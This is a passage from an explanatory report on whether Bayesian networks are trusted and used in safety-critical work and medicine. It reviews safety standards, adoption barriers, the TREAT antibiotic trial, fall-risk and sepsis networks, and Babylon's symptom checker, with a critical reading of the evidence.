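The networks from City University try to predict software reliability from development records, an approach that has also met official scepticism. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that offers no guidance on predictions from development metrics because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but notes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

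Britain's Ministry of Defence is more flexible. Its standards 00-055 and 00-056 require developers to argue, with evidence, that their system is safe, but don't prescribe one set of tests. Developers can therefore submit evidence about a network's tables and data, though they still have to persuade the assessor that it is sufficient.

Douthwaite proposes demanding the most evidence for the variables that matter most to safety. Engineers would rate each variable by how strongly it affects the network's output and how serious the resulting failure could be. This is a good way to divide limited effort, but the rating of a variable's effect depends on the network itself. If the developers left out an important arrow from a variable, the network will understate that variable's effect, and it will get less attention than it needs.

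A newer technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), deals with AI more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect against mistakes by AI. For the fire detector, such protection could be a heat switch that sets off the extinguishers above a fixed temperature, whatever the network calculates. Engineers could test the switch in the usual way, and the network would no longer be the only defence against a missed fire. But the switch wouldn't prevent false alarms, and it might react later than the network.

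The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Analog Devices' *Desirable properties of software* gives late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for the next edition.

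## Are the models used, and do they improve decisions?

An accurate Bayesian network may go unused or may not improve the decisions of the people who use it, but most published tests measure only accuracy. Medicine has the best evidence on use and decisions, because hospitals record what happens to patients and researchers can assign some wards to use a program and compare them with wards that don't.

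### Why so few networks reach the clinic

*Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues, 2021) reviewed networks meant to help doctors or patients make decisions. The reviewers narrowed 3,810 papers to 116, which described 111 systems, and found no widespread use in clinical practice. They included Fenton and Marsh, who build such networks themselves and had no obvious reason to play down the networks' success.

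The review covers only papers from 2012 to 2018 and excludes naive Bayes models, so it leaves out earlier products such as the pathology program Intellipath. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that it could also miss systems that companies or hospitals use without publishing anything about them.

Many of the papers were probably not serious attempts to change medical practice. McLachlan, Dube and colleagues (2020) studied the same collection in *Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* and found that some papers, written entirely by computer scientists and mathematicians, used a disease mainly to test a new method. Heart disease, cancer, mental illness and lung disease made up 59% of the conditions covered, and these already attract plenty of other research and tools.

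Kyrimi and colleagues sort the barriers to adoption into six groups:

1. The data are poor, incomplete or stored differently in each hospital.
2. Clinicians resist new technology, especially if it disrupts their work or challenges their autonomy.
3. The model lacks credibility, for example because it leaves out a well-known risk factor.
4. Nobody has shown that it affects clinical decisions.
5. Its predictions aren't accurate enough.
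6. Nobody has shown that it works for other groups of patients.

This list comes from what the developers wrote in their papers, not from asking doctors why they stopped using a program or never started. Few developers discussed barriers at all, and even fewer linked a barrier to a way of overcoming it. Kyrimi and colleagues think this lack of planning is very likely the reason for the low adoption. It may well contribute, but the antibiotic adviser TREAT had overcome most of these barriers and still lost its users.

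### TREAT: better prescriptions, but no lasting use

Doctors who suspect a serious bacterial infection often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. TREAT uses a Bayesian network that links symptoms, infections, bacteria and antibiotics, and can predict 22 pathogens or groups of pathogens.

Suppose the network gives one type of bacteria a probability of 60% and another 40%. A narrow antibiotic that works against 90% of the first type and 50% of the second has a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% chance of working. A broad one that works against 95% and 90%, respectively, has a 93% chance. But heavy use of broad antibiotics encourages resistance, so TREAT compares the benefit to the patient with drawbacks such as resistance.

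The developers first compared TREAT's advice with what doctors had prescribed. For 70% of patients, TREAT chose an antibiotic that worked against the bacteria later identified, compared with 57% for the doctors. These figures come from a study of accuracy separate from TREAT's randomised trial, although *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Agard, Roman and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the trial.

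The trial tested whether TREAT's advice changed treatment for 2,326 patients in Israel, Germany and Italy. It randomly assigned whole wards to use TREAT or not. Assigning individual patients would have been less reliable, because a doctor who learned something from TREAT's advice about one patient might apply it to the next. Among patients whose treatment could be judged, 73% received appropriate treatment on the wards with TREAT and 64% on the others, or one more for every 11 patients. On the wards with TREAT, hospital stays were also shorter and doctors used fewer broad antibiotics.

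Researchers can judge a prescription this way only if the laboratory identifies the bacteria. In a Danish study, *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT*, the laboratory did so for only 162 of 511 patients admitted with a suspected infection.

The trial was too small to show whether TREAT saved lives within a month. *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013) later examined six-month survival among 1,683 patients at one of the hospitals.

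| Patients compared with the control wards | Survival on control wards | Survival with TREAT | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the TREAT wards | 71% | 74% | 0.2 |
| Only those treated as TREAT advised | 71% | 77% | 0.04 |
| Everyone with a bacterial infection | 68% | 71% | 0.1 |
| Those with a bacterial infection, treated as TREAT advised | 68% | 74% | 0.04 |

Leibovici and colleagues conclude that the data support an effect on survival. But the two statistically significant results come from patients whose doctors chose to follow the advice. Doctors may have followed it more often in straightforward cases, and those patients would have been more likely to survive anyway.

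Comparing all patients on the two sets of wards is fairer, and gives a difference of three percentage points. With this many patients, the true effect could be anything from one point worse to seven points better. Reliably detecting a difference of three points would take about 3,500 patients in each group, four times as many as this hospital had.

TREAT later went into routine use at two Israeli hospitals, Beilinson in 2015 and Rambam in 2017. Leibovici, Paul and colleagues report in *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions* that appropriate treatment improved by 24–51% and the death rate fell by 12%. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because other things may have changed at the hospitals over the same period.

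Doctors' use of TREAT declined "until it was almost nil", and the hospitals dropped the program. The "after" figures cover the whole time TREAT was installed, so they may include many patients whose doctors never consulted it.

Leibovici and colleagues say that such a program should be part of the patient's electronic record, so that doctors enter data and prescribe in one place. It should also help with doses and feel instantaneous. None of these requirements concerns the network's probabilities. A doctor with a full ward may reasonably skip a program that takes several minutes per patient, even if it gives better advice on average.

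### Programs that read the record themselves

A hospital in the Seoul area avoided this problem with a network that predicts which patients are likely to fall. The network took its data from the electronic record and gave nurses on six wards new results every morning (Cho, Jin and colleagues, 2021, *Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk*). When a nurse opened the record of a patient at risk, the system showed an alert and a list of suitable precautions. Patients on these wards had a risk assessment every day, while nurses on six comparison wards, using an older checklist, assessed patients on only about a quarter of days.

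Over two years, falls decreased from 1.92 to 1.79 per 1,000 patient-days on the wards with the network and increased from 1.95 to 2.11 on the comparison wards. But the hospital had not assigned patients at random, and those on the comparison wards were four years older on average and twice as likely to have a history of falls. Falls that caused injury were slightly more common on the wards with the network, though this could be due to chance.

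The timing also makes the result hard to interpret. Falls dropped by 30% as soon as the network was introduced, but nurses recorded almost no precautions aimed at specific risks during the first year. These became common only in the last six months, when 29.5% of at-risk patients received them, compared with 18.1% on the other wards. The early drop must therefore have had some other cause, such as chance or greater awareness of falls.

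The network's probabilities seem to have been poorly calibrated too. It labelled patients "at risk" when their probability of falling was above 15%, which happened on 24.5–34.6% of patient-days. If those patients had really had at least a 15% chance of falling each day, the wards would have had more than 35 falls per 1,000 patient-days instead of about two. The network could still pick out the patients who most needed help, but its 15% should not have been presented to patients as their actual chance of falling that day.

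Like TREAT, the pneumonia program ePNa advises on antibiotics. It follows official treatment guidelines, so its results aren't evidence for Bayesian networks, but they show how a hospital can get doctors to use such advice. ePNa takes its data from the electronic record, and local doctors promoted it and trained their colleagues. In *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022) introduced it in stages at 16 American hospitals. Doctors used it for 67% of eligible patients overall, but only 36% in the smaller rural hospitals.

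Deaths within 30 days fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, partly because the later patients were younger and less ill. That difference alone would have been expected to lower the death rate by 1.4 percentage points. The hospitals also didn't adopt ePNa in random order. According to AHRQ's *Scaling and Dissemination of an Effective Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pneumonia*, the same hospital group still uses ePNa, now in 22 emergency departments.

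### Recent work on sepsis

Bayesian networks are promising for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, because doctors have to act before all the test results are in, and a network can work with whatever is available. But Agard and colleagues, who favour the method, write that few of these models have become working clinical tools. Their explanation is much the same as the one given for TREAT. Hospitals need to connect the models to their records, developers need to test them in several places, and clinicians have to want them.

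One of the largest studies, *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm* (2023), tested a network called SepsisFinder on the records of 82,852 hospital admissions.

| Method | AUC (1 is a perfect ranking) | Average share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| SepsisFinder | 0.950 | 19% |
| NEWS2, the usual warning score | 0.872 | 15% |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 0.949 | 24% |

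The last column averages over different alarm thresholds. SepsisFinder beat the usual score on both measures and gave earlier warnings than either alternative. The decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, ranked patients equally well and raised fewer false alarms, so the network's main advantage was its earlier warnings. Whether these help depends on what doctors do with them, which the study couldn't test because it used past records.

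Doctors may not act differently when they see a model's output. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review of research related to nursing, includes a randomised trial of a septic shock alert based on two other machine-learning models. About 39% of patients got early treatment whether or not doctors could see the alert, and the alert made no material difference to how many went into shock.

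### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a British company, offered a symptom checker directly to the public. Kyrimi and colleagues mention a claim that Babylon had the largest Bayesian network in the world, but their evidence came from limited marketing material.

In 2018 Babylon's researchers compared the program with seven doctors on 100 written cases. They reported that its diagnoses were about as accurate as the doctors' and that its advice on how urgently to seek care was safer on average. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) criticised this study in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* because doctors had entered the symptoms, although the program was meant for patients. They also noted that the study had no tests of statistical significance and that one doctor's poor results had made the program look better by comparison. They found no convincing evidence that the program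 would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do significantly worse.

In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, Babylon's Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) then proposed ranking diseases by how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if each disease were cured. A network normally ranks diseases by probability, but a probable disease may have nothing to do with the symptoms.

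Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of elderly smokers have emphysema, which causes chest pain in 1% of them. Independently, 2% have angina, which causes chest pain in half of them, and 5% of all elderly smokers have chest pain for a harmless reason. An elderly smoker with chest pain then has a 33% chance of having emphysema and a 17% chance of having angina, so the usual ranking, by probability, puts emphysema first. But curing the emphysema would remove the pain in only 4.5% of these patients, while curing the angina would remove it in 15%. The new ranking, by how often a cure would remove the pain, puts angina first, as a sensible doctor would.

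Richens and colleagues tested both rankings against 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. On average, the doctors included the correct disease in their lists 71.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the usual ranking and 77.3% for the new one. Both rankings used the same network, so the improvement came from how the diseases were ranked, not from better probabilities. The new ranking requires the network's arrows to represent causes correctly.

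The test was much larger than the one in 2018, but part of the earlier criticism still applies. The cases were written descriptions, so neither the doctors nor the program had to question a frightened patient who might leave out the most important symptom. The study also did not follow any patients to see whether the program's advice helped them. Babylon's British business went into administration in 2023, but that is not evidence for or against the network's accuracy.

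Language models now do well at similar tasks and can also hold the conversation with the patient. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had Google's AMIE and 20 primary care doctors hold typed consultations with actors playing patients, in 159 scenarios. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. This test was more realistic than Babylon's written cases, but actors follow a script, and the study didn't measure the effect on real patients.

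Language models will probably replace Bayesian networks for general symptom checking, since they can process patients' own words and don't require experts to fill in thousands of probabilities. Networks are more likely to remain in use for narrower tasks, such as predicting falls, where the data arrive in a fixed form and a hospital may want to inspect every number. A language model could also extract findings from a doctor's notes for a network to use, or suggest initial values for the network's probability tables.

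### Outside medicine, silence proves little

Engineering, transport and security have a similar gap between building networks and using them, although there is less evidence. There is no published record of a safety decision based on the Dutch air safety model CATS, and the Bayesian networks built for Britain's railways don't seem to have gone into regular use. But NASA's flight engineers used Vista to monitor the space shuttle's engines, the US Department of Defense licensed Site Profiler to rate the risk to its bases, and engineers used networks learned from radar data to develop collision warnings for aircraft.

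Most of the networks that people used supported one specific, recurring decision, such as whether to shut down an engine. CATS had no such clear purpose. A clear purpose may matter more than accuracy in whether a network gets used, since the department licensed Site Profiler when nobody had good evidence that its estimates were right.

A lack of published reports is also weaker evidence in these fields than in medicine. A hospital team that puts a network into daily use will usually want to publish the results. A printer manufacturer has little reason to tell its competitors how well its troubleshooter works, and an intelligence agency may be forbidden to publish anything.

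Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network is in use. If a medical network in use has an 80% chance of appearing in a published report, finding no report lowers the probability that it is in use to 17%. If a security network in use has only a 10% chance of appearing in one, finding no report lowers the probability only to 47%.

It is even harder to find out whether these networks improve outcomes. An army can compare a vehicle's predicted reliability with its breakdowns, and a manufacturer can count how many repairs its engineers get right the first time. But if a base that used Site Profiler has never been attacked, it is hard to tell whether the program helped to deter terrorists or whether none ever considered attacking the base.
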